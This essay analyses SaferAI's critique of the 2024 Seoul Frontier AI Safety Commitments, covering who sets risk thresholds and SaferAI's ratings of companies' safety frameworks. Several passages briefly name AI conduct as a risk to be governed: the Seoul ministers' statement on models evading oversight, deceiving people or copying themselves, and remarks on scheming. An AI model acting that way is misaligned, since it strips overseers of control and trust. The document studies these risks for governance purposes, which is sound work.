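# SaferAI's critique of the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

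## What AI companies promised in Seoul in May 2024

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen AI companies promised not to develop or deploy an AI model if they could not keep its severe risks below an intolerable level. The promise is one of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary text that the British and South Korean governments secured and announced. "Frontier AI" in the title means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, objected to letting the companies decide what level of risk is intolerable.

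Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, a nonprofit that has worked since 2023 on how AI companies manage risk. He now sits on its board, and Henry Papadatos is its executive director. Much of SaferAI's work goes into technical standards. James Gealy, its standardization lead, co-leads the project for a European standard on AI risk management and edits an international standard on testing large language models, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. SaferAI therefore has a stake in the dispute, because its staff help write the kind of outside rule that could replace a company's judgment.

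SaferAI's main funders in October 2024 were the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to Chow's TIME article *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (2024). The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $311,000 from Tallinn for SaferAI, $111,000 of which depends on matching donations from others. Adam Gleave, who gave SaferAI a grant through the funding site Manifund, wrote that it had several institutional and private funders from the AI safety field but could not disclose a detailed list.

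### Safety frameworks and two kinds of threshold

Each company that signed in Seoul undertook to publish a safety framework, a document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. A few companies already had one. OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and its second version, excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), gives a fair idea of the genre: OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels and does not release a model at the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and keeps track of these documents.)

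A risk threshold is a level of risk above which a model counts as unacceptable unless the company reduces the risk. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so a complete threshold must specify both. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite an example from the US aviation regulator, which says the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They sketch a similar threshold for AI, in which a model must not raise by more than Y percentage points the likelihood that cybercriminals use it to cause X amount of economic damage, with X and Y still to be set.

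A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers extra safeguards. Anthropic's framework has included one for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes such rules as if-then commitments, in which a company decides in advance how it will respond if a model reaches a given capability.

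A capability threshold doesn't include a probability of harm. This makes it easier to use, because companies can test what a model is able to do, while estimates of the resulting risk are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds. But they want each company to decide first how much risk it will accept, and to use that figure to help set the capability threshold. When the three researchers were writing in June 2024, companies did not appear to have such limits, so the researchers found it unclear whether the capability thresholds then in use kept risk acceptable.

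A note at the end of the Seoul commitments lets companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. A company can therefore keep its commitment to set thresholds without quantifying the harm it is prepared to risk.

### The eight points

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the official text, has eight numbered points grouped under three outcomes.

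| Outcome | Point | What each company promises |
|---|---|---|
| Companies identify, assess and manage risks | I | To assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training, and to consider outside evaluations as appropriate |
| | II | To set out thresholds for intolerable risk, and to monitor how close a model is to them |
| | III | To explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds |
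| | IV | To set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it |
| | V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this, and to take account of international standards and emerging best practice |
| Companies are accountable | VI | To keep to points I–V, with internal roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources |
| Companies are transparent to outsiders | VII | To report publicly on implementation, with exceptions for information that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit |
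| | VIII | To explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing its risks, its safety framework and its adherence to that framework |

In a preamble, the companies affirm that they will carry out other practices, including red-teaming (deliberately trying to find a model's dangerous behaviour), protecting unreleased models from theft, and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images.

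In point IV, companies promise to set out processes for continuing to develop and deploy a model only if "they assess" that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguards can achieve this, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is strong language for a voluntary document, but each company makes the assessment itself. Under point I, companies should consider results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate", but point IV doesn't require these outsiders to agree before a company goes ahead.

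Two other provisions give companies leeway. Point VIII includes the words "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. The preamble lets a company change its approach as the science develops, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A company could therefore raise a threshold as a model approaches it. The company would have to explain the change publicly, but nobody would have the power to block it.

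The companies were to show that they had done all this by publishing their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but several missed the deadline. Nine of the first sixteen signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. Judging by the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, they are Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax. The British government last added names to its own page on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

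### Who sets the thresholds under point II

The dispute is about the five sentences of Point II. In the first, companies undertake to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". This wording doesn't specify who deems the risks intolerable, but the companies set the thresholds, because each point in the list completes the words "They will", and "They" refers to "Organisations". In the second sentence, the companies also undertake to check whether a model has breached those thresholds.

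Under the third sentence, companies should define the thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". Input is less than approval, since a company that asks for its government's advice and rejects it has still had input. "Should" is also weaker than the "will" that governs the list, and "as appropriate" lets the company judge when to ask. The text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which is France for Mistral AI and the United States for the nine American companies. It does not mention countries whose citizens only use the models, though they might count among the "trusted actors".

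Under the fourth sentence, the thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which a company's home government is a party. This is the only way a threshold set by governments or another outside body could enter the commitments. If states wrote one into an agreement, the companies based in those states would have made a soft promise to respect it. The sentence had little practical effect in May 2024 because no such agreement on AI thresholds existed.

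Under the fifth sentence, companies should explain to the public how they decided on each set of thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. The closing note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. These provisions are useful because an outsider who has the reasoning, an example and a testable threshold can at least argue that the threshold is in the wrong place. However, the text sets no standard for the quality of the explanation and names no body to receive complaints about it.

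Press reports that week differed on who would set the risk thresholds. In The Next Web's *New global AI safety commitments echo EU's risk-based approach* (2024), Maria Koskinen of Saidot, a Finnish AI governance company, said that the commitments let organisations determine their own thresholds, and contrasted this with the EU's AI Act. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* had a subheading saying the thresholds were "to be decided in France", and reported that the companies had agreed to define them in coordination with governments and others. An article on Nordot included both accounts, reporting that trusted actors would define the thresholds but also citing Koskinen's explanation that the companies would.

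Koskinen was right, because the wording lets the companies decide and gives everyone else a consultative role. Tech Monitor was also close to the text when it reported that the thresholds had no common, precise definition and that signatories had pledged to take outside input. The confusion probably comes from the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, which combined in one sentence the input from governments and the publication of thresholds before the French summit. Read quickly, that sentence suggests that companies and governments would agree on a single set of thresholds, but each of the sixteen companies had to produce its own framework for the Paris summit.

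In the same press release, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, said it was vital to get international agreement on the "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous without adequate safeguards. She was excited that many parties had agreed to set out such lines. A reader of her comment could easily miss that each party had agreed to draw its own lines, and that where the lines should go was still open.

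### The ministers' statement of 22 May

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed a separate statement on the second day of the summit, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They acknowledged that governments had a role in working with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without appropriate safeguards. They planned to do this with the "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

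The statement gives two examples of abilities that could pose severe risks. One is the ability to meaningfully help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself without permission. Both are close to the capability thresholds that companies were writing into their frameworks. The statement doesn't set a level at which help or evasion becomes severe, since those levels had yet to be decided.

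The UK government's press release of the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, called this an agreement "to develop shared risk thresholds". That wording is firmer than the document's. The ministers planned to develop proposals for consideration, but they did not promise to adopt a threshold and attached no consequence to failing to produce one.

In that release, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would establish thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". A severe risk deserves serious attention, whereas an intolerable risk requires a company to stop unless it can reduce the risk. Even if the ministers had achieved everything they aimed at, they would have defined severe risk and, unless they then went further, left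 companies to define intolerable risk.

Still, a shared definition of "severe" would have given outsiders a standard for judging company thresholds. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, had asked for something similar when the companies signed, saying that thresholds need to be interoperable between companies and countries. A definition in the ministers' statement would have had wide reach, because the home governments of fifteen of the sixteen original company signatories signed the statement. China, where Zhipu.ai is based, took part in the day's discussions but is not on the list of signatories.

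## What SaferAI praised and criticised

SaferAI's 2024 statement on the Seoul commitments is unavailable, so the best guide to SaferAI's reasoning is what its founder, Siméon Campos, wrote before the summit and what the organisation published afterwards.

### Campos's objection in 2023

Campos had formed the objection well before Seoul. In July 2023 he published an article on the OECD's AI policy site about basic safety requirements for AI, in which he called for "unprecedented safety measures". That October, a week before Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park, he criticised company safety policies directly in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, posted under the name simeon_c.

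A responsible scaling policy is an early kind of safety framework. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the nonprofit METR described them as a first step that companies could take by themselves, and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

Campos approved of two principles behind the policies: a company should have to meet stated safety requirements before it continues, and it should test its models' abilities rigorously. Both are in the Seoul commitments. He criticised the policies for leaving out the step with which risk management normally begins. In the industries he had been studying, above all nuclear power, an organisation first defines how much risk it will accept, in likelihood and severity. It then lists the risks, estimates them, reduces them to that level, monitors them and reports to the people exposed.

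The policies started from capabilities instead, and described likelihood in words where Campos wanted numbers. Anthropic's policy called it "unlikely" that a model at its third AI safety level, ASL-3, could survive in the real world after copying itself. Campos replied that it makes a huge difference whether "unlikely" means one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand, and he doubted that Anthropic's staff could show it was below one in a thousand. If a lab calls something unlikely and it then happens, nobody can tell whether the lab managed the risk badly or had bad luck.

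Campos had a similar problem with a capability threshold that METR had proposed for biological weapons. A model would cross it once most people with a life sciences degree could, with the model's help, do about as well at developing a weapon as specialists with PhDs working without AI. Campos asked why the threshold required most of them, and whether it would be fine if only a tenth could. These questions can't be answered without a stated level of acceptable risk.

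Campos most harshly criticised what he called the white knight clause. The clause, an option in METR's proposal that also appeared in weaker form in Anthropic's policy, let a company proceed with a dangerous system if it feared that worse companies would otherwise get there first. The company would have to justify its decision to its board, its employees and the state. Campos expected every company to present itself as the good one. He wrote that "it's not the role of a company to decide" whether to increase catastrophic risks for society as a whole.

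The Seoul text improved on this last point, at least on paper. Point IV makes no exception for a company that fears its rivals, although a company can still rewrite its framework if it explains why. The numbers are still missing, since the commitments let companies define thresholds by capabilities alone. Campos had also asked companies to rename their policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to admit that they couldn't show the policies were sufficient. The Seoul text's title is close to the one he proposed, but the text doesn't include that admission.

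Campos's post demands both that a company state its risk tolerance in numbers and that somebody outside the company set it. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard he used for comparison, helps only with stating the tolerance. Under it, the organisation itself specifies how much risk it may take, after considering stakeholders' views. Campos admitted that risk experts from other industries found the ISO standards extremely weak. He argues for an outside decision because the company chooses the risk while other people bear it.

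Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, found the post frustrating. He agreed that the existing policies were insufficient but thought the real disagreement was about how they would affect later regulation. He thought writing such policies into law early would make better rules easier to get, because AI's growing economic impact would keep creating opportunities to legislate. Campos thought there was too little time for that, and expected labs to push a weak version that policymakers would struggle to tell from a strong one.

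Events have partly supported Hubinger's view. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that by December 2025 legislators were using company frameworks as a source and point of reference. But if those frameworks are weak, borrowing from them would also make Campos's fear come true.

### Other reactions in May 2024

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who was leading an international scientific report on AI safety, also welcomed the Seoul commitments, particularly the promise to halt models that pose extreme risks. He added that this promise would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit: 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). His view is compatible with SaferAI's but less specific, because a regulation could force companies to keep their promises and still let them set the thresholds.

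Beth Barnes of METR took a position closer to SaferAI's when she called for international agreement on red lines, though she didn't ask for them to be numerical. An agreement between countries would set the thresholds externally, so no single company could change them.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows companies' safety policies closely, partly thought the commitments were the best possible short of every company adopting one specific policy. But he wrote that hardly anyone paid attention to what the existing policies contained or whether companies followed them, so a company might publish a basically meaningless policy without people noticing. He thought it was "absolutely crucial" where companies set their thresholds and whether their safeguards were adequate, but that both were hard to evaluate or write commitments about. He wished the commitments had mentioned scheming, in which a model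 secretly pursues aims of its own, and the risks from models that companies use only internally.

Francine Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, stated SaferAI's objection most plainly that spring. She called it problematic that companies determine what is safe and what is dangerous, and then choose voluntarily what to do about it. Katzke, Simonelli and Hendrycks (2024) gave their verdict in the headline of the Center for AI Safety's 30 May newsletter, *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*.

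So SaferAI was not alone in wanting outside rules. What it added was a proposal for what the outside rule should be about.

### The case for stating a risk tolerance

SaferAI set out its fuller argument in autumn 2024, shortly after it released its first company ratings. Its premise was that every capability threshold implies a risk tolerance, whether or not the company has thought about one, because a company that considers its safeguards good enough for a given level of capability has accepted whatever chance of disaster remains. Anthropic, for instance, had written that its policy aimed to keep risks to society "below acceptable levels", but did not say what those levels were. According to SaferAI, no AI company at the time stated its tolerance in numbers.

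Leaving out a number for the risk hides what people disagree about. SaferAI's staff described a conversation they had often encountered. One person thinks the ASL-3 safeguards are too weak because, even with them in place, a scenario that could kill more than a million people is quite likely. The other puts the chance at about 5% and finds that acceptable, because they think it can't go much lower and holding back would be at least as risky. They started with a technical standard but ended up disagreeing about how likely the disaster is and how much risk is worth taking. Tests of the model can help only with the first question.

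SaferAI also suspected, without offering evidence, that some companies were already making such estimates but keeping them private because numbers seem unserious. It is easier to accept its related worry that a company in a race has reasons to rely on a few friendly experts and make low estimates, and that outsiders can't challenge a threshold that comes with no justification.

SaferAI's argument about regulators connects a stated risk tolerance with an externally defined threshold. A regulator that writes capability thresholds and safeguards into law has to keep revising them as the technology changes. SaferAI thinks it is much easier to set and impose a risk tolerance and leave companies to show that they meet it.

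The precedent is nuclear power. US regulators require reactor designs to have a calculated chance of core damage of no more than one in 10,000 per year, and Campos noted in 2023 that the best operating plants were at about one in a million. Early estimates of this kind were poor. SaferAI says that making them still forced experts to publish their methods and invite criticism, and that experts and regulators refined the estimates together until everyone understood much better how reactors fail. This is a good reason to start before the numbers are reliable. However, nuclear regulators could demand the calculations and question them, so this history is weak evidence of what happens when a company publishes a number by itself.

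### From a tolerance to a threshold

An invented example shows what the number would do. Suppose, as in the conversation above, that a model has a 5% chance per year of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people. Multiplying probability by severity gives

0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000 expected deaths per year.

If the tolerance is 1,000 expected deaths per year, the annual chance of this disaster can be at most 0.1% (1,000 ÷ 1,000,000), so the company has to make it fifty times less likely.

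To turn this into engineering targets, the company needs a risk scenario that breaks the 5% into steps. Say there is a 50% chance that attackers get full use of the model, by stealing it or defeating its safeguards, and a 10% chance that they then cause the disaster, which gives 5% overall. Better protection can lower the first probability but not the second, so to get the total down to 0.1%, the company has to cut the chance of full use from 50% to 1%.

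The same sum for weaker and stronger models gives a different requirement for each:

| Chance that attackers with full access cause the disaster | Highest tolerable chance of full access | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | No extra safeguards needed |
| 10% | 1% | Strong protection against theft and misuse |
| 50% | 0.2% | Protection five times stricter again |

The capability threshold lies just above the first row, where the model could push the risk past the tolerance if there were no mitigations. The figures in the middle column are the mitigation objectives. SaferAI wants companies to publish each threshold with its objective, and its own example pairs ASL-3 with a security standard it calls level 4. A company that published this calculation could still be wrong about the 10%, but critics would know which figure to dispute.

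In February 2025 SaferAI proposed a full risk management framework. Most of the risk management work happens before the final training run begins, so that it can proceed in parallel with capabilities work. SaferAI conceded that, to keep the framework readable for people in AI, it had not yet made it fully adequate.

A numerical risk tolerance can still be lax. In 2023, Campos used a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humans as one illustrative risk criterion. With about eight billion people alive, that allows at least 80,000 expected deaths, eighty times the limit in the example above. Elsewhere in the same post he used a 1% chance of the same outcome, which allows ten times as many. He wasn't recommending either figure, but the difference between them shows how much depends on who picks the number, so stating a tolerance doesn't remove the need for an outside decision.

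Multiplying probability by severity is also a choice, because it treats a certain loss of 1,000 lives as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million. A society might reasonably fear the larger disaster more, and a regulator could account for that by setting separate limits for different severities.

### Replies to the argument

The most serious reply is that nobody knows these probabilities. Koessler and colleagues had preferred capability thresholds for this reason. Campos had made part of their case himself when he explained that engineers can quantify the risk of a nuclear plant, but not of a new language model, because they understand how the plant works and how it can fail. The Centre for the Governance of AI made risk thresholds one focus of its regulatory research in 2024, according to its annual report.

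SaferAI answers that leaving out the estimate doesn't remove the uncertainty, because a company that declares its safeguards sufficient has made an estimate anyway. I think this is right, but it supports publishing a range with reasons more than setting a hard limit. If honest estimates of the same model's risk run from 0.01% to 5%, a limit of 0.1% can't determine whether the company may release it, and a company that wants to release it will prefer the experts with the lowest estimates.

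Research on the estimates is still at an early stage. SaferAI began in 2024 with AI-enabled cyberattacks as a proof of concept. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list open questions about what rigorous, quantitative modelling should look like in practice. SaferAI's director, Henry Papadatos, co-wrote the paper.

Another reply is that leaving the number out can be useful. *The current state of RSPs*, a reference post from the months before the Paris summit, says that people who disagree about when warning signs will appear may still agree on what to do if they do. Two people who put the chance of a disaster at 5% and 0.01% could both sign a rule that a company must tighten its security once a model can help a novice build a weapon. If they had to agree on a probability first, they might never agree on the rule. This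 approach works well for deciding that a company should respond, but less well for deciding how strong the response must be, which is the question SaferAI's two speakers couldn't resolve.

Defenders of the Seoul text can also point out that point II already asks for input from governments. That input would be more useful if companies stated, as a number, how much risk to the public they consider acceptable. Officials who see only a capability threshold can comment on its wording but can't tell what level of risk the company accepts, though even if they knew, they could only advise.

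Finally, governments in 2024 had little experience of judging AI companies' safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) warns that regulators would probably need time to develop the skills and tools to assess them, and suggests starting at once. This lack of expertise is a weaker objection to governments setting a risk tolerance than to their checking whether companies stay within it. How many expected deaths a society will accept is a political question, and legislators answer similar questions about aircraft and reactors. Checking whether a company's model stays within the limit takes technical staff and access to the model.

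Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* quoted criticism that evaluators could examine models only if the companies agreed. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but in late April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, Politico reported that three of them had yet to do so.

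## How SaferAI scored the companies afterwards

On 2 October 2024, a little over four months after the Seoul summit, SaferAI published its first ratings of how well AI companies manage risk. Campos told Chow that the ratings would fill a gap as long as governments weren't making such assessments themselves. Yoshua Bengio endorsed the ratings, saying "We can't let them grade their own homework," a concern that applies equally to thresholds.

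### Six companies on a scale of 0 to 5

SaferAI scored each company from 0 (no risk management) to 5 (strong risk management). *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's account of its method, lists three dimensions. For risk identification, SaferAI looked at whether a company used the existing literature, searched for unfamiliar dangers and worked out step by step how each could lead to harm. For risk tolerance and analysis, it looked at whether the company stated a risk tolerance, translated it into capability thresholds and mitigation objectives, and had tests that could detect when a model crosses a threshold. For risk mitigation, a company needed concrete safeguards and evidence that they would meet the objectives.

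Anthropic scored highest, at 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated Google DeepMind and OpenAI "weak" and Meta and Mistral AI "very weak", and gave xAI a score of 0. Overall, the companies scored lowest on risk tolerance, since none had stated theirs in numbers.

SaferAI read what companies had published and did not test any models. TIME corrected Chow's article the day it was published to say that the researchers had assessed the companies' red-teaming procedures and had not done any red-teaming themselves. Campos said xAI got the lowest possible score, 0, because it had published almost nothing about risk management. The score therefore does not measure whether Grok 2, xAI's model at the time, was more dangerous than its competitors.

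SaferAI left internal governance out of this round of scoring. It thought governance mattered, but good governance improves everything else a company does about risk, so a separate score might count it twice. One reader of SaferAI's post objected to the focus on leading companies, arguing that even if all of them behaved responsibly, openly available models would allow the same harms a few years later.

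### The February 2025 framework

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) added governance as a fourth component. They want a named person to own each risk, the board to oversee senior managers' decisions about risk, and an independent audit function to challenge those decisions. They argue that governance should be a separate component of AI risk management because the industry has little regulation and its risk management is new.

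The paper also generalised the pairing of capability thresholds with mitigation objectives. A "key risk indicator" is any measurable proxy for risk, usually a model's capabilities, and a "key control indicator" measures how well safeguards work. According to the paper, companies in practice have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so they can often vary only how capable the model is.

Campos and colleagues suggest using structured surveys of experts to connect the indicators to actual harm. Experts might say, for example, which cybersecurity task a model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Campos and colleagues also slightly relax the demand for numbers. For now, a company may describe the harm in words and quantify only its probability, for instance by setting a limit of 10% a year on the chance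 that someone damages critical infrastructure with a language model's help.

According to the paper, regulators should set the risk tolerance through democratically legitimate processes. Until they do, each developer should state and document its own tolerance, consult the public, seek guidance from regulators where it can, and justify any significant departure from what other industries accept. SaferAI based its later scoring criteria on these interim recommendations for developers.

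### The July 2025 ratings

SaferAI released its second round of ratings on 17 July 2025, using 65 criteria and replacing the 0 to 5 scale with percentages. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) gives as examples of the criteria whether companies test with third parties and whether they disclose how often they evaluate their models. TIME reported that Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and that none of them rated better than "weak".

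Google DeepMind, which had scored about twice as high as Meta in 2024, now scored lower. Campos told TIME that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. He also called it an "egregious failure" that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 model without sharing safety information. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the ratings didn't take into account all of the company's safety efforts. This is true, because SaferAI had chosen to score only the safety frameworks now, so the Gemini release can't have lowered Google's score directly either.

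Anthropic's score fell too. The company had committed to tackling insider threats by the time it released models of Claude 4's calibre, but it dropped those commitments days before the Claude 4 release. Campos called this "very bad process". Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME's request for comment.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published grades on the same day. Its six experts also used nonpublic information that companies chose to provide. Like SaferAI, they ranked Anthropic first, with a C+, and OpenAI second, with a C. But they gave Google a C− and Meta a D, whereas SaferAI had ranked Meta above Google. The institute uses SaferAI's ratings as one of its inputs, so their agreement about Anthropic and OpenAI is weaker confirmation than it seems.

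### The December 2025 paper

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray, Campos and Papadatos published the full method and extended it to twelve companies. These were the Seoul signatories that had published a framework as of October 2025. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI, had not published one and were not scored, although xAI had received a 0 in 2024 after publishing almost nothing. Leaving out these six makes the industry as a whole look better than it is.

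Raters gave each criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, depending on how fully the framework addressed it. Risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance each count for a quarter of the total. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two others reviewed the results, and all four researchers discussed them until little disagreement remained.

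Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18.5%. Behind the two leaders, G42 scored 25%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 19%, Amazon 18%, xAI 17%, Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 52%, about 2.8 times the median, if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion. (beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes SaferAI's ratings site as giving 53%.) Companies could therefore improve a lot by copying one another, but much less on risk tolerance, where the same calculation gives only 23% because even the best frameworks are weak.

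#### Comparing the rounds

Anthropic's score nominally fell from 2.2 out of 5 (44%) in October 2024 to 35% in July 2025. SaferAI told TIME that its more detailed method accounted for some of the differences. In 2024 it had also given credit for model cards (documents that companies publish about individual models) and research papers, but it came to think that this favoured larger companies. The 2024 scores also left out governance, which made up a quarter of the total in 2025.

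It is possible to undo one of these changes by averaging only the other three dimensions in the December paper:

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 paper | December 2025 without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 35% | 35% | 29% |
| OpenAI | "weak" | 33% | 33% | 32% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 22% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | "weak" | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | 17% | 16% |

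If governance were left out of the scores, OpenAI would be first and Anthropic would fall further, so governance can't explain Anthropic's fall. Nobody outside SaferAI can tell how much of the fall came from Anthropic's weaker commitments and how much from the narrower set of documents. xAI's rise is easier to interpret, because it had published a framework by February 2025 and SaferAI now had something to score.

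#### The 2026 revision

Stelling and colleagues revised the paper in 2026 and retitled it *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each lost a point, and the median score became 18%. The score for combining the best practices rose to 54% because the revision corrected an error, not because companies had improved. The December version had put the best achievable score for risk analysis and evaluation at 30%, but its own figures for the two parts of that dimension imply 39%.

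The revision also shows how much the scores depend on the raters' judgement. On the criterion about halting development when safeguards are inadequate, Meta went from 75% to 50% and OpenAI from 25% to 50%, although neither had updated its framework during the analysis. A change of this size moves a company's total by about 0.8 points, so the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too small to mean much, though the gap between either of them and Cohere is large enough to be meaningful.

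Two companies changed their frameworks, and SaferAI marked both down for it. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outsiders access to unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as AI progress at about twice the 2020–2024 rate, then removed that figure. It lost marks for its thresholds and risk tolerance, but its total score stayed at 20%. Because the total covers 65 criteria, a company can make an important threshold vaguer without changing its score much.

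Anthropic released a third version of its policy while the authors were finishing the revision. The new version dropped the company's promise to pause on its own if necessary, and came with a long public explanation. Anthropic's score of 34% appears to be based on the previous version, so it is probably out of date.

#### Documents and practice

G42 outscored Google DeepMind and Meta, mainly because of its governance. It had set up a management committee for AI risk and promised annual external audits. The bigger developers may have something to learn from it. But Stelling and colleagues also suggest that G42 may have scored well because companies further from the frontier face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes it easier for them to write ambitious documents.

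A company can also fail to do what its framework promises. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results, but xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. A score can also be too low if a company manages risk well but writes little about it. SaferAI responds that companies have little reason to keep non-sensitive plans secret, and that a safety team too weak to get commitments into a public document may also be weak inside the company. This is plausible but untested, and SaferAI suggests comparing documented commitments with actual practice as future work.

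### How the criteria treat a threshold that a company sets itself

SaferAI's objection to Seoul was that companies would decide for themselves how much risk is intolerable, so one might expect the ratings to penalise this. They hardly do. The weights in the December paper make it possible to work out how many points out of 100 each relevant criterion is worth:

| What earns credit | Points | Best mark given to any company |
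|---|---|---|
| Stating a risk tolerance, at least in words | 2.3 | 75% (Meta) |
| Adding probabilities | 2.3 | 10% (OpenAI, Meta, Magic) |
| Stating both probability and severity in numbers | 2.3 | 0% |
| Consulting the public or seeking regulators' guidance on the tolerance | 0.9 | 10% (Google DeepMind) |
| Justifying any departure from other industries' norms | 0.9 | 0% |
| Showing by risk modelling that thresholds and safeguards keep risk below the tolerance | 3.3 | 25% (several companies) |

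The consultation criterion, for example, is half of a part that makes up 20% of the score for setting a tolerance. That score makes up 35% of risk analysis and evaluation, which is itself a quarter of the total:

0.5 × 0.20 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.00875, or about 0.9 points out of 100.

SaferAI therefore penalises a company for a risk tolerance that is missing, vague or unjustified, but very little for choosing that tolerance alone. A company that consulted nobody, but stated its tolerance fully in numbers and justified it, would lose less than one point, while leaving the tolerance unstated would lose it seven points. The criterion for stating a tolerance defines it as the most risk "the company is willing to accept".

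This follows from the February 2025 fallback. No regulator had set a tolerance that a company could adopt, and it would make little sense to mark companies down for governments' failure to set one. But the criteria could have given more weight to outside input, which the Seoul commitments say companies should seek when they define thresholds. Eleven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on consultation about risk tolerance. Some of those companies may have consulted officials about capability thresholds, but the criterion doesn't cover that kind of consultation.

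SaferAI is stricter about companies that judge their safeguards by how much risk their competitors accept, and does not give them full credit for risk modelling. Stelling and colleagues found more clauses that allow this than in 2024. OpenAI, for instance, says it may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a model without comparable protection. This resembles the white knight clause that Campos attacked in 2023.

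The paper's prose and main table disagree in places, including on risk tolerance. In the prose, xAI has the most quantitative approach, at 33%, but in the table it gets 13% for setting a tolerance and nothing for either of the criteria that require numbers. The table is safer to rely on because its component scores add up to within a point of the published totals.

### Did the Seoul critique shape the ratings?

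The ideas behind the ratings predate the Seoul summit. Campos had complained about missing risk tolerances in October 2023, and in January 2024, four months before the summit, SaferAI published a comparison of OpenAI's framework with its competitors' policies. When SaferAI launched the ratings, it said it had designed them to be compatible with the EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima Process, according to Chow. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) likewise names the EU's code of practice and the Hiroshima Process as benchmarks for the second round. Neither source mentions the Seoul commitments.

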